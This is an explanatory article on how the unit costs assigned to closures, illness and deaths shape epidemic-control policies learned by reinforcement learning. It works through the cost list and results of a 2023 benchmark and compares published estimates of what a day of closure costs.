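# How the costs assigned to closures, illness and deaths shape pandemic policies learned by reinforcement learning

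## How an optimiser is set to control a simulated epidemic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, called the reward. Since 2020, many research groups have applied it to epidemics. The program acts as a health authority. Every day or every week it sets the level of school closures, workplace closures, mask rules or vaccination, and its choices affect how many people in a simulated population fall ill, recover or die. The reward is usually minus the total cost of closures, illness and deaths, each counted at a unit cost that researchers choose before training begins. The policy that the program learns depends on these unit costs.

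The program learns by trial and error in a simulator because, as *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic* (2025) points out, experimenting on a real population would be neither feasible nor ethical. Everything the program learns about epidemics therefore comes from the simulator and the cost list.

### The simulated epidemic

Many of these simulators are compartmental models, which divide the population into groups by state of health and use equations to move people between the groups. The simplest is the SIR model, with susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R) people. Alamo, Reina and Milla Gata (2020), in *Data-Driven Methods to Monitor, Model, Forecast and Control Covid-19 Pandemic*, write it as three equations:

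dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − μ I

dR/dt = μ I

N is the size of the population, β the rate of infection and μ the rate of recovery. In the first equation, people leave the susceptible group at a rate that rises with the number of infectious people and the number still susceptible. The second equation adds these people to the infectious group and subtracts those who recover, and the third adds those who recover to the recovered group. If μ is 0.2 per day, a person stays infectious for five days on average.

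The reproduction number, R₀ = β/μ, is the average number of people one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Early in an outbreak, S is close to N, and the number of infectious people, I, changes roughly as e^(μ(R₀ − 1)t), so it rises if R₀ is above 1 and falls if R₀ is below 1. S shrinks as people are infected, and I starts to fall once S drops below N/R₀, the point of herd immunity. For R₀ = 2, that is half the population. In this model, a closure or a mask rule lowers β, while vaccination takes people out of S without their passing through I.

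Researchers usually add compartments to the basic SIR model, for instance for people who are in hospital or have died. The basic model groups the dead with the recovered, so the simulator must count deaths separately before a reward can penalise them. An agent-based simulator instead follows individual people, each with their own contacts and movements, and models the infection spreading between them.

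### The decision problem

The usual framework is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built on this framework that covers one year in 52 weekly steps. The state is the number of people in each compartment, split by region or age if needed. The action is the setting of every intervention for the coming week, such as 82% school closure. The transition rule determines the next state, in practice by running the simulator for a week. The reward is the negative of that week's costs.

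The program tries to maximise the sum of rewards over the whole horizon:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … + γᵀ r_T

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight. Mai and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a cost in the last week of the year counts about 60% as much as the same cost in the first week.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every state of the epidemic. A plan is the sequence of actions that the policy yields in one run. There are too many possible plans to check one by one. Mai and colleagues count 8⁵², a 47-digit number, for three measures that can each be on or off in each of 52 weeks.

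In an invented example of one weekly step, a town of 100,000 people has 90,000 susceptible, 1,000 infectious and 9,000 recovered. The program reads these three numbers, though some simulators provide only test results and hospital admissions, as in a real outbreak. It then keeps half of the town's 20,000 pupils at home for the five school days. This adds up to 50,000 closure person-days, each being one person kept from school or work for one day. The closure lowers β from 0.4 to 0.3 per day, while μ stays at 0.2. The simulator then steps the equations forward seven days, and 0.2% of the people who leave the infectious group die. The assigned costs are $12 for each closure person-day, $100 for each day that a person is infectious and $150,000 for each death. The table compares the result with the same week with the schools open.

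| | Schools half closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| New infections | 2,300 | 3,993 |
| Closure cost | $0.60 million | $0 |
| Illness cost | $0.86 million | $1.13 million |
| Death cost | $0.52 million | $0.68 million |
| Reward for the week | −1.98 million | −1.81 million |
| Infectious people at the week's end | 1,577 | 2,732 |

Keeping schools open is about $170,000 cheaper in that week alone, but the next week then begins with 2,732 infectious people instead of 1,577. If schools are open in the second week in both cases, that week costs $2.76 million after a closure and $4.64 million without one. The closure therefore saves $1.88 million in the second week, far more than the $170,000 it added in the first. Some of that saving may only be postponed costs, since most of the town is still susceptible, and the outcome depends on the later weeks. The program therefore has to maximise the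 long-run sum rather than the weekly figure.

Training repeats such steps many thousands of times, from settings that are close to random at first. Three methods recur in this literature:

- Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each available action in the present state, and then takes the action with the highest estimate.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how far a single update can move it.
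- Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy alongside a second network that estimates the value of its actions, and adds a bonus for varied choices so that exploration continues.

Deep Q-learning suits a small set of actions, such as three levels of lockdown, while PPO and SAC can also handle settings that vary continuously. The method affects how close the program gets to the best policy, but the simulator, horizon, discount factor and costs determine which policy is best.

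### From a cost list to a reward

In its general form the reward for one step is:

r = −(intervention costs + illness costs + death costs)

Each term is a quantity from the simulator multiplied by a unit cost from the researchers' list. The three terms are person-days of closure times the cost per person-day, infectious days times the cost per day, and deaths times the cost per death.

Only the assigned costs determine how the program weighs lives against schooling. Multiplying every cost by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, because the policies keep their order, but multiplying only the death cost by ten may change which policy is best. If the death cost is zero, a death in the example above is no worse for the reward than a recovery, since both just remove a person from the infectious group.

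The optimiser's reward need not be measured in dollars. In their survey *Empowering Epidemic Response*, Liu, Liu and Liu (2026) describe a lockdown study by Harshad Khadilkar and colleagues in which the reward adds up lockdown days, infections and deaths with weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 2.5. They criticise such weighted sums because a badly chosen weight can hide other reasonable trade-offs between health and livelihood. Some researchers keep the objectives separate for that reason.

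Researchers sometimes set costs without trying to measure them. The reward in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (2025) subtracts a penalty for straying from a target number of infections, a further penalty for overshooting it by more than half, and a cost for restrictions. The paper sets the cost of full lockdown at 15 times that of limited social distancing. It cites studies of COVID-19 that suggest five to six times, but uses the larger factor to separate the two tiers more sharply and so bring out general patterns. That is reasonable in a study of algorithms, but it makes the resulting policy a poor guide to how long a real lockdown is worth its cost. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) instead estimates costs for the setting it studies, using experiments and feedback from experts.

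### Origins

Researchers were looking for ways to minimise the total cost of an epidemic long before they used reinforcement learning to do it. Sethi (1974), in *Quantitative Guidelines for Communicable Disease Control Program*, looked for the level of medical effort that would minimise the present value of social and medical costs over a fixed period. Sethi and Staats (1978), in *Optimal Control of Some Simple Deterministic Epidemic Models*, did the same for three simple models with treatment and inoculation as the controls. Both papers use optimal control, the branch of mathematics that finds the best way to control a system whose equations are known.

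Claude Lefèvre introduced the decision process to epidemic control in *Optimal Control of a Birth and Death Epidemic Process* (1981). In his model, the authority can change the levels of quarantine and medical care at any time, and the aim is to minimise expected discounted losses and control costs over an unlimited future. He gave conditions under which the best levels of both never rise as the number of infectious people rises, so effort is greatest while the outbreak is small. The 2023 benchmark paper cites this result with the direction reversed. Some histories of the field start later. *Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine allocation policies using Bayesian m-top exploration* (2026), for example, credits Yaesoubi and Cohen with introducing the idea of using a decision process to learn policies that respond to an epidemic.

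Researchers began applying reinforcement learning to outbreak response shortly before COVID-19. In *Context matters* (2019), Probert, Lakkur and colleagues used it to develop human-readable response policies for foot-and-mouth disease that depend on the state of the outbreak. Pieter Libin and colleagues then applied deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to school closures in an influenza pandemic. Many studies of COVID-19 followed from 2020.

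Reinforcement learning, the newer method, mainly adds feedback. Optimal control in its usual "open-loop" form computes a whole plan in advance, assuming that the spread of the disease and the effects of the measures are fully known. Gemignani, Landi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time responses to epidemics*, contrast this with a "closed-loop" policy, which responds to the epidemic as it unfolds. Both methods depend on the costs assigned. *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (2026) uses no reinforcement learning, but it also minimises a total of mitigation and infection costs that someone had to specify.

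### The field in 2026

The most recent review, *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026), covers 13 peer-reviewed studies in which a deep reinforcement-learning program chooses measures such as closures, distancing and masks. The studies came from a search of four databases in December 2025. Six use compartmental models, six use agent-based models and one combines the two.

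In 11 of the 13 studies, the reward balances the severity of the epidemic against social or economic cost. Five of these 11 measure that cost only by how strict the policy is, without separately accounting for its effects on incomes or schooling. Bolshov and Chumachenko identify such simplified economic costs as a weakness of the field and find that they often have no basis in real economic indicators. The two remaining studies reward only a reduction in infection and set a fixed budget, for example of weeks of school closure, which the program may not exceed.

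The field is larger than these thirteen papers. The search terms favoured agent-based work, and the list omits the benchmark of Mai and colleagues, which uses compartmental models. Liu and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed up to July 2025, found 49 papers and kept 19, six of which they classify under the balance between lives and livelihoods. Only two papers appear in both reviews.

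According to Bolshov and Chumachenko, the studies consistently report that the learned policies outperform simple rules or the record of real governments. But the comparisons favour the learned policies, because they are tested in a simulator like the one they were trained in and often scored on the reward they were trained to maximise, while nobody tuned the competing rules to the costs in that reward. One of the 13 studies, by Shuvo and colleagues, reports its results only as reward and not as infections or deaths averted, so a reader who disagrees with how it weights the costs has little basis for judging the policy.

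These programs learned their closure policies in simulation, and researchers tested them there as well. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* makes the test more realistic by fitting its model to intensive-care records from England and comparing its controllers with what the government did over 300 days, but the patients whom the controllers spare are still simulated. The newest work, *EpiWorld* (2026), has language models choose the measures. As a baseline, it re-implements the PPO method from the 2023 benchmark and also trains it inside a model of the epidemic. Bolshov and Chumachenko want researchers to work with health agencies to try such tools as decision support during live outbreaks. Reinforcement learning has already worked in a real epidemic, though not for controlling closures. Liu and colleagues describe a system named Eva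 that allocated scarce tests among travellers at 40 entry points on the Greek border during the COVID-19 pandemic.

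## A complete cost list and the plan it produced

In eight of the 13 studies that Bolshov and Chumachenko review, the program chooses among three to six levels of restriction, so it can rarely keep one measure and drop another. Mai and colleagues' 2023 benchmark gives each measure its own setting and unit cost. The paper lists all the costs, so a reader can see how they led to the plan and check much of the result by hand.

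### The benchmark

The simulated population has 2 million people, of whom 100 are infectious at the start of the year. Mai and colleagues drew on work with a public-health body, which a non-disclosure agreement keeps anonymous, and they use three models of disease:

- SIR is the basic model with three groups.
- SIRV adds two vaccinated groups, one for each dose of a two-dose vaccine. Immunity wears off, so recovered people can catch the disease again.
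- C15 has 15 compartments, which separate mild from severe illness and include hospital and quarantine. It also allows reinfection.

Each model has two sets of actions. Set A contains mask-wearing and vaccination, and set B adds school closure and workplace closure. The six combinations have names such as SIR-A and SIRV-B.

Every action is a number from 0 to 1. For masks, it is the compliance level m, which changes the infection rate from β to (1 − 0.8m)β, so full compliance cuts transmission by 80%. For vaccination, it is the share of about 10,000 available doses that people receive each day. For closures, it is the share of pupils or workers who stay at home, which reduces contacts inside schools or workplaces.

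The underlying simulator is EpiPolicy, which the same group built for teams of planners. In *Planning Epidemic Interventions with EpiPolicy*, Tariq, Mannino and colleagues explain that the user writes two short functions for each measure. The effect function changes the epidemic, for example by multiplying β by some factor, and the cost function adds dollars to a running total. For masks, the cost function multiplies a daily price by compliance and by the number of people alive. The simulator runs both functions at every time step. The software doesn't tie a measure's cost to its effect, so a user can enter numbers that make masks both cheap and powerful.

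Mai and colleagues trained PPO and SAC for 30,000 weekly steps in each environment, or about 577 simulated years. They repeated the training with four random seeds, the starting values for the computer's random choices, to see how much luck affected the outcome. They compared the learned policies with three baselines:

- Aggressive closes all schools and workplaces for 120 days and then keeps them half closed. Mask compliance is 80%, and 85% of the population gets vaccinated within nine months.
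- Lax never closes anything. Everyone wears a mask all year, and 70% of the population gets vaccinated within 12 months.
- Random draws every setting at random from its range.

### The costs

The last column of the table converts each cost into closure person-days at $1.80.

| Item | Unit cost | Closure person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Mask-wearing | $0.05 per person per day | 0.03 |
| Vaccination | $40 per person vaccinated | 22 |
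| School closure | $1.80 per affected person per day | 1 |
| Workplace closure | $1.80 per affected person per day | 1 |
| Infection | $173 per infectious person per day | 96 |
| Hospital stay | $250 per person per day | 139 |
| Death | $100,000 | 55,556 |

The paper gives no source for these figures. All except the one for workplace closure had already appeared in *EpiPolicy*, a magazine article about the simulator by Mai, Mannino and colleagues (2021). They call the figures "purely illustrative and fictitious" and add that real estimates often require a thorough analysis of data from the region concerned. The 2023 paper reprints the numbers without this warning.

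The plan that follows is therefore no guide to whether a real government should close its schools, but it is a good demonstration of how a cost list works. The list prices a person-day of closure at $1.80, far less than most workers earn in a day. Even at that low price, closures turn out not to be worth their cost.

### What each policy cost

The next table gives each policy's total cost over the year, in millions of dollars. For PPO, SAC and Random, it shows the best of the four seeds.

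| Policy | SIR-A | SIR-B | SIRV-A | SIRV-B | C15-A | C15-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 42.9 | 42.1 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| SAC | 43.4 | 73.4 | 99.9 | 169.2 | 65.6 | 128.6 |
| Lax | 104.4 | 104.2 | 122.4 | 115.6 | 167.6 | 166.6 |
| Aggressive | 135.9 | 1,576.0 | 166.3 | 1,577.1 | 139.9 | 742.9 |
| Random | 94.1 | 693.5 | 1,008.3 | 717.4 | 559.3 | 387.7 |

PPO has the lowest costs in every case, and its results vary little across seeds, with a standard deviation of at most $1.5 million. Its results also barely change between set A and set B. Having closures available lowered PPO's costs by $0.8 million in SIR, $3.3 million in SIRV and $0.1 million in C15, but all of these differences may be noise.

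Nearly all of PPO's $1.53 billion lead over Aggressive in SIR-B comes from the cost of closures. Aggressive costs $135.9 million in SIR-A, which has no closures, and $1,576 million in SIR-B, which includes them. Everything else is the same, so the extra $1.44 billion, about 94% of PPO's lead, is the cost of closures minus the savings from any illness they prevented.

The closure schedule alone does not explain the size of this bill. At $1.80 per person per day, $1.44 billion covers 800 million person-days of closure, or 400 days per resident, but the schedule amounts to only 242 days of full closure (120 full days plus 244 at half strength). The simulator could reach 400 by charging many residents twice a day, once for school and once for work. In C15-B, however, the same schedule adds only $603 million, or about 168 days per resident. Prevented illness cannot account for the difference,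 because the entire cost in C15-A is $139.9 million. The paper does not define "affected person", although the closure bill depends on that definition as much as on the $1.80 rate.

Lax is a fairer baseline, and PPO's costs are 60% lower than Lax's in SIR-B, 32% lower in SIRV-B and 73% lower in C15-B. These are real improvements, but Lax is not a strong policy either, because it keeps everyone in masks all year, however many people have been vaccinated. In SIR-A, random settings cost $110.4 million on average, close to Lax and less than Aggressive. Lax never uses closures and the simulator is deterministic, so Lax should cost the same in sets A and B, but its two SIRV totals differ by $6.8 million. Differences of a few million dollars in this table therefore probably mean little.

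SAC did much worse once closures became available. Its best cost in SIRV rose from $99.9 million to $169.2 million, well above Lax's cost. If closures account for the whole increase, SAC kept each resident at home for about 19 days in the year with no benefit. Mai and colleagues suspect that the tuning caused this, because they adjusted SAC's training settings only on SIR-A, the simplest environment.

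### The learned plan

For SIRV-B, the best PPO plan enforces masks and vaccinates as many people as possible for almost 150 days. By then, most people have been vaccinated or too few susceptible people remain to sustain another outbreak, and the plan relaxes both measures. It never closes schools or workplaces. Mai and colleagues report similar plans in the other five environments.

The cost list makes this plan easy to check. Masks for 2 million people at $0.05 a day cost $100,000 a day, or $15 million over 150 days. Vaccinating 10,000 people a day at $40 each costs $400,000 a day, or $60 million. This covers 1.5 million people by day 150, three quarters of the population, which fits the description. Together the two measures cost $75 million of the reported $78.9 million total, leaving only about $4 million for illness. If the reported total includes the discount factor of 0.99, the measures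 account for roughly a tenth less than $75 million, and illness accounts for about $11 million.

PPO's plan beats Lax by a total of $36.7 million in SIRV-B. Leaving discounting aside, Lax spends $36.4 million on masks and $56 million on vaccines, which together is $17 million more than PPO spends. The remaining $19 million or so must be the cost of illness that PPO avoided, presumably because it vaccinated people much sooner than Lax, which vaccinates fewer than 4,000 people a day.

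The plans for the other environments cannot be quite as similar as the paper suggests. They may share an order of events, but they must differ a good deal in how many people they vaccinate. In SIR-B the whole year costs $42.1 million, which is less than the cost of 150 days of vaccination at the full rate. After paying for 150 days of universal masking, the rest of that sum would vaccinate at most about 680,000 people, a third of the population. C15-B has the same problem, with a total of $45.2 million.

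It is also unclear whether PPO found the cheapest plan. In theory, actor-critic methods such as PPO settle on a policy that small changes cannot improve, but a very different policy might still be better. A year of universal masking without any vaccine costs $36.4 million, less than half of PPO's total in SIRV-B. More people would fall ill, and the cost of their illness could easily cancel the saving, but the benchmark doesn't include this plan as a baseline.

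### Why closures lose

Closures compare poorly with masks mainly because masks cost $0.05 per person per day, one thirty-sixth as much as closures, and full compliance with masking removes 80% of transmission.

If everyone wears masks and this cuts transmission by 80%, each infectious person infects only a fifth as many others, so an outbreak shrinks from the first day if R₀ is below 5. Closures can still reduce transmission further, but by a smaller amount. Suppose closing everything halves transmission. That lowers it from 100% to 50% of its normal level without masks, but only from 20% to 10% with them. The closure costs the same in both cases, but prevents only a fifth as much transmission when everyone wears masks.

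Under the learned plan, the remaining illness in SIRV-B costs between $4 million and $11 million over the whole year, which is the most that closures could save. Keeping all 2 million residents at home for one day costs $3.6 million at $1.80 each, even if the simulator charges each of them only once. A closure that prevented all of the remaining illness would therefore have to end within one to three days to pay for itself. Closures still work in the model, but masks, which cost much less, have already prevented almost everything closures could prevent.

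This holds only if masks are that effective. In a trial of EpiPolicy described by Tariq and colleagues, some health officials asked whether the model exaggerated the effect, since small children do not wear masks and nobody wears one at home. The 2021 article used a 50% cut at full compliance, and only outside the home.

Estimates from studies of COVID-19 are lower still. *Mask wearing in community settings reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Leech, Rogers-Smith and colleagues, 2022) combined a survey of about 20 million responses with case counts from 92 regions between May and September 2020. It estimated that transmission falls by 25% (uncertainty range 6% to 43%) when the share of people who report wearing a mask rises from zero to 100%. Most masks at the time were cloth or otherwise unrated, so better masks may reduce transmission more. *Quantifying the preventive effect of wearing face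 masks* (Britton, 2021) converted the results of four studies to a common measure and found that compulsory masks lower the reproduction number by 15% to 40%. Another problem is that the program can set compliance to 100% at will. In the data that Leech and colleagues used, mandates raised mask-wearing by only 8.6% on average.

The difference between 80% and 25% can change the course of an epidemic. Take a disease with an R₀ of 2.5 that keeps people infectious for five days, in the same population with the same 100 first cases and 10,000 vaccinations a day. After 30 days of full masking, about 4 people are infectious if masks cut transmission by 80%, and about 8,000 if they cut it by 25%. In the second case the epidemic is still growing, and closures to curb it might well be worth $1.80 a day.

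The results for Random suggest the same. Random sets mask compliance to 50% on average, which cuts transmission by about 40%, the top of Britton's range. Adding random closures lowered the average cost from $2,798 million to $812 million in SIRV and from $905 million to $415 million in C15, even with the cost of the closures included. The closures raised the average cost only in SIR. This is weak evidence because vaccination was also random and the SIRV-A results varied widely between seeds, but it is the closest the benchmark comes to a test with less effective masks.

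### How little the death cost matters

SIR and SIRV have no compartment for the dead, and the paper describes no other way of counting them. The death cost therefore appears to play no part in four of the six environments, including SIRV-B, the source of the plan above. The $250 hospital cost also appears to play no part in those four. The 15-compartment diagram in the 2021 article does have a compartment for the dead, which patients reach from critical care in hospital.

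Even when deaths are counted, they add little to the total cost. The 2021 article applies nearly the same cost list to an invented country of about one million people. School closures, masks, and mass screening with contact tracing all run at high intensity for four months. Planners then either drop these measures or keep them at half strength, and they vaccinate either slowly or quickly. The fast vaccination drive costs an extra $100 million to set up.

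| Vaccination | Other measures after four months | Infections | Deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Dropped | 659,938 | 591 | $2,021 million |
| Slow | Half strength | 5,818 | 7 | $381 million |
| Fast | Dropped | 12,160 | 2 | $327 million |
| Fast | Half strength | 419 | 2 | $479 million |

In the worst case, the 591 deaths cost $59 million, about 3% of the total. Roughly one infection in 1,100 ends in death, so the expected death cost per infection is about $90, half the listed cost of one infectious day. Doubling the death cost would raise the worst-case total by 3% and leave the order of the four options unchanged. If C15 has a similar fatality rate, its learned plan is mostly a response to the cost of sick days and provides very little information about how many closure days a life is worth. The $100,000 assigned to each death is a small fraction of the values that US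 agencies use.

In the example, the same costs favour restrictions when vaccination is slow but not when it is fast. With slow vaccination, keeping the other measures at half strength saves $1.64 billion. With fast vaccination, it costs an extra $152 million and prevents about 11,700 infections and no deaths, or about $13,000 per infection prevented. School closures are among these measures, but the example does not separate their effect from that of masks and screening, so they may have contributed little to the saving.

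### What the study did not test

Mai and colleagues warn that the learned policies are "heavily influenced" by the values that describe the disease and the measures. For example, they say the program might use workplace closure, which it left out, if closure were cheaper or reduced infections at work by more. They did not test this. Every result in the paper uses the same cost list and assumes that masks cut transmission by 80%.

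In the published paper, Mai and colleagues suggest exploring the question by comparing plans for a disease that spreads easily with plans for one that does not, or plans for vaccines of high and low efficacy. In the preprint, they note that officials often do not know such values early in an outbreak, and propose giving these values to the program as part of the state. A single round of training would then produce a policy that yields a different plan for each set of values, and officials could see how the plan changes as they vary an assumption.

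The paper leaves the final choice of strategy to policymakers, because it may involve factors the model leaves out, such as culture or politics. The published results do not show how cheap closures would have to be, or how ineffective masks would have to be, before the plan without closures stopped being the cheapest.

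## What a day of closure, a mask and a vaccination are taken to cost

The benchmark's figure of $1.80 for a day of closure had no source. Other studies based their estimates on wages, national accounts or surveys of parents, and their figures range from about $6 to more than $200 per person per day of closure. Some of this variation reflects real differences between countries and kinds of closure, but much of it depends on what researchers assume would have happened without the closure order and whom they count as affected.

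### The loss that an order causes

The cost of an intervention is what people would have earned, produced and learned in the same epidemic without it, minus what they earn, produce and learn with it. Comparing with a normal year overstates this cost, because many people avoid restaurants and cancel trips during an epidemic even when the law doesn't require it, and businesses lose their custom. Suppose output is normally 100, would fall to 85 in an epidemic without the intervention, and falls to 80 with it. The intervention costs 5, but a comparison with a normal year would put its cost at 20.

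Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, measured this difference for the United States using mobile-phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses. They compared places in the same commuting zone that were under different orders because they were in different states or counties. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Attributing the whole fall to the orders would therefore overstate their effect more than eightfold. Traffic also began to drop before the orders took effect, and it recovered only modestly when states repealed them.

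Visits to shops are an imperfect measure of output, and these figures are from 2020, when fear of infection was high. They also don't apply to schools, because closing a school keeps home even the children whose parents would have sent them.

If fear keeps many people at home even without a closure order, the cost of an order should vary with the state of the epidemic. An order issued when deaths are high adds little to the loss because people are already staying at home, while the same order before the first deaths empties businesses that would have been full. A fixed daily cost ignores this difference. But an order also prevents fewer infections when deaths are high, because people who would have stayed at home anyway were not going to infect anyone at work. In the benchmark, only the program's own measures change the infection rate, so the whole fall in contacts is attributed to the closure.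 Combining that simulator with a cost that covers only the extra loss would overstate the net benefit of closures.

When estimating the cost of a lockdown, some studies allow for losses that would have happened without one. In *Health and economic costs of early and delayed suppression* (2021), Kompas and colleagues allowed for a 6% global downturn that they expected with or without an Australian lockdown. Others include those losses in the cost. *An age-structured SEIR model for COVID-19 incidence in Dublin, Ireland* estimates the cost of lockdowns from the change in gross domestic product (GDP) since the same week of the previous year, so its estimate also includes business lost because of the virus itself.

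Jain, Uddin and Ibrahim (2024), in *SIR-RL*, trained a program on a cost of this kind. They fitted a cubic curve to India's GDP and its score on the stringency index, which rates the strictness of government restrictions from 0 to 100. The curve cannot separate the effect of restrictions from that of the epidemic and the world recession. Along the curve, GDP falls slightly as strictness rises to about 26, recovers a little up to about 49, and then drops by more than 13 points by 100. Between 26 and 49, tightening restrictions in the model therefore both reduces infections and raises output, which is probably an artefact of the fit.

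### Lost wages and lost output

The simplest way to price a closure is to count a day's lost wages for everyone it keeps at home. Gemignani and colleagues use an average wage of $625, which is weekly in their parameter table but daily in their text. The weekly figure is more plausible for Italy and works out to $89 a day. They multiply the wage by the share of people told to isolate and by the number of people alive, excluding those in quarantine or hospital and those who have recovered from a symptomatic infection. This counts a lost wage for children and pensioners too. Only about 23 million of Italy's 60 million residents had a job, so counting only workers would reduce the figure to roughly $34 per resident per day.

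The confusion over units also affects the cost of a death relative to a closure. The simulator charges the $625 wage once for each week of isolation, but the formula for a death multiplies it by 365 to get a year's earnings. If the wage is weekly, the death cost is seven times too high, and if it is daily, the closure cost is seven times too low. Either way, the formulas as printed make a death worth seven times as many closure days as they would with consistent units.

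Lost output is a broader measure, since it includes profits as well as wages. *A general framework for optimising cost-effectiveness of pandemic response* (Nguyen and Prokopenko, 2022) puts the cost of a full lockdown of Australia at $1.4 billion a week. It scales this down to about $130,000 a week for a simulated town of 2,393 people, then multiplies by the share of people who comply. Gemignani and colleagues, in contrast, assume 70% adherence when they calculate infections but count the cost for everyone under the order.

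The figure of $1.4 billion a week comes from Higginson, Milovanovic and colleagues (2020), who report in *COVID-19* that the Australian Treasury estimated the cost at "more than" A$1.4 billion. For a population of 25.7 million, that is A$7.80 per resident per day, or about US$5.70 at the exchange rate Nguyen and Prokopenko use elsewhere in their paper. Nguyen and Prokopenko write both this cost and the value they place on health as "$". If the value on health is in US dollars, their program counts Australian dollars as US dollars, which makes lockdown 38% more expensive than in the Treasury's estimate.

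Later Australian figures are much higher. *What vaccination rate(s) minimize total societal costs after ’opening up’ to COVID-19* uses the Treasury's weekly costs of A$3.2 billion for a strict lockdown, A$2.35 billion for a moderate one, A$0.65 billion for low-level restrictions and A$0.1 billion for a minimum set of public-health rules. The strict lockdown figure equals A$18 per resident per day. *Epidemiological modelling of the health and economic effects of COVID-19 control* uses A$210 million a day for the state of Victoria, which had about 6.7 million people, or A$31 per resident. The cost used to train a program for an Australian town could therefore differ by a factor of four, depending on which of these published figures its designers picked.

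The three figures range from about 4% to about 15% of a day's output per head. They are probably this low partly because Australia let large industries such as construction and mining continue. Chinese lockdowns cost far more by this measure. *A Metric of Societal Burden Based on Virus Succession* relies on a calculation that two weeks of lockdown cut a month's GDP by 31%, so each day of lockdown cut about two thirds of a day's output. A cost estimated from one country's lockdowns may therefore be badly wrong for another's, even after adjusting for income.

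Neither wages nor output covers everything people lose. The later Treasury costs exclude harm to mental health, and the Chinese study leaves out mental illness and the worsening of chronic disease because it lacked data. GDP does not count a parent's unpaid care for a child or an evening with friends. Estimates can also count too much. Australia's wage subsidy, announced at A$130 billion, moved part of the loss from workers and employers to taxpayers, so adding it to lost output would count the same loss twice.

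### Closed schools

Pupils earn nothing, so studies usually base the cost of closing schools on the working time that adults lose. Brown, Tai and colleagues (2011), in *Would school closure for the 2009 H1N1 influenza epidemic have been worth the cost?*, simulated every resident of Pennsylvania. They assumed that a closure takes up all the working time of teachers and other professional staff, and affects 71.5% of households caring for children. They used median daily wages of $162 for a parent, $212 for a teacher and $336 for other professionals.

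These inputs imply about $18 per pupil per day for staff and up to $61 for parents, or up to $79 in all. The paper's headline figure is $120,000 per school per day, which at $79 a pupil would require schools of about 1,500 pupils. Pennsylvania's public schools averaged roughly 550, which puts the cost at about $220 per pupil. The published wages and staffing ratios do not explain the difference between $79 and $220.

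Closing schools for eight weeks cost about $21 billion, while the influenza that still occurred cost between $0.3 billion and $1.3 billion. Closure cost more than it saved in every scenario, even when Brown and colleagues assumed the disease was 100 times as deadly. The 95% range for the cost of closure is wide, from $8 billion to $46 billion, and the variation in parents' wages, from $42 to $346 a day, must account for a good part of that.

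In *Cost-effective length and timing of school closure during an influenza pandemic*, Nishiura, Ejima and colleagues (2014) reached a less negative result for Japan. They charged about $100 for each day a parent missed work and used a survey to find out how often this happened. A parent had to take leave in 10.4% of households without an infected child and 26.7% of households with one. In their model population of one million, this comes to about $15 per child per day. They still found closure too expensive for the mild 2009 influenza, but worth its cost for a disease at least three times as deadly.

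The two studies assign very different costs to closure, but this explains only part of their disagreement, because they also differ in how they value a death and how long schools stay closed. If the Pennsylvania estimate used the Japanese rate of parental absence instead of 71.5%, it would fall from $79 to about $27 per pupil per day. The Japanese rate may be too low for long closures, since the paper mainly considers closures of one to three weeks, and a grandparent who can help for a week may not be able to help for eight. Nishiura and colleagues also left out wider business losses because they expected these to matter only in longer closures.

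*Economic Evaluation of Individual School Closure Strategies* (Wong, Goldsman and Tsui, 2016), a study of Hong Kong, puts a value on a child's day as well as an adult's. A day at home costs HK$585 (about US$75) for a child and HK$638 (about US$82) for an adult, so a closure costs about US$157 a day when a parent stays home with one child. The best strategy closed individual schools when cases appeared there and prevented about 830,000 infections, at US$1,145 each. The total cost, including the remaining illness, was US$1.28 billion, almost four times the US$330 million the epidemic cost without this strategy.

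None of the three studies includes the cost of lost learning, which may be the largest cost of all. *The Economic Impacts of Learning Losses* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2020) estimates that pupils who lose about a third of a school year can expect roughly 3% less income over their lives. To value a child's death, the Hong Kong study uses the present value of the child's future earnings, HK$2.72 million. Three per cent of that is about HK$82,000, or HK$1,360 (US$174) for each of 60 lost school days. This is more than twice what the study charges for a child's day at home.

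This rough calculation assumes that pupils learn nothing while schools are closed and never catch up, though good remote teaching would reduce the loss. It also ignores the learning that would be lost even if schools stayed open during an epidemic, with many pupils and teachers off sick. But even a quarter of the estimated amount would add $44 a day, nearly three times the entire Japanese figure. The lost earnings come decades after the simulated year ends, so a program can only take them into account if its designers charge their present value on the day of the closure.

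### The prices in one unit

The table converts these figures into US dollars without adjusting for inflation between studies. It spreads weekly amounts over seven days.

| Closure | Published figure | Spread over | US$ per closure person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark | $1.80 per affected person per day | Pupils and workers at home | 1.80 |
| Australia, early Treasury estimate | A$1.4 billion per week | All residents | 5.70 |
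| Australia, later estimate, strict lockdown | A$3.2 billion per week | All residents | 13 |
| Japan, schools | ¥10,020 per absent parent per day | All children | 15 |
| Victoria, lockdown | A$210 million per day | All residents | 23 |
| Hong Kong, schools | HK$585 per child, HK$638 per adult per day | Each person at home | 75 or 82 |
| Pennsylvania, schools, from wages and staffing | $162 to $336 in daily wages | Pupils | 79 |
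| Italy, distancing | $625 per week | Nearly all residents | 89 |
| Pennsylvania, schools, from the headline figure | $120,000 per school per day | About 550 pupils | 220 |

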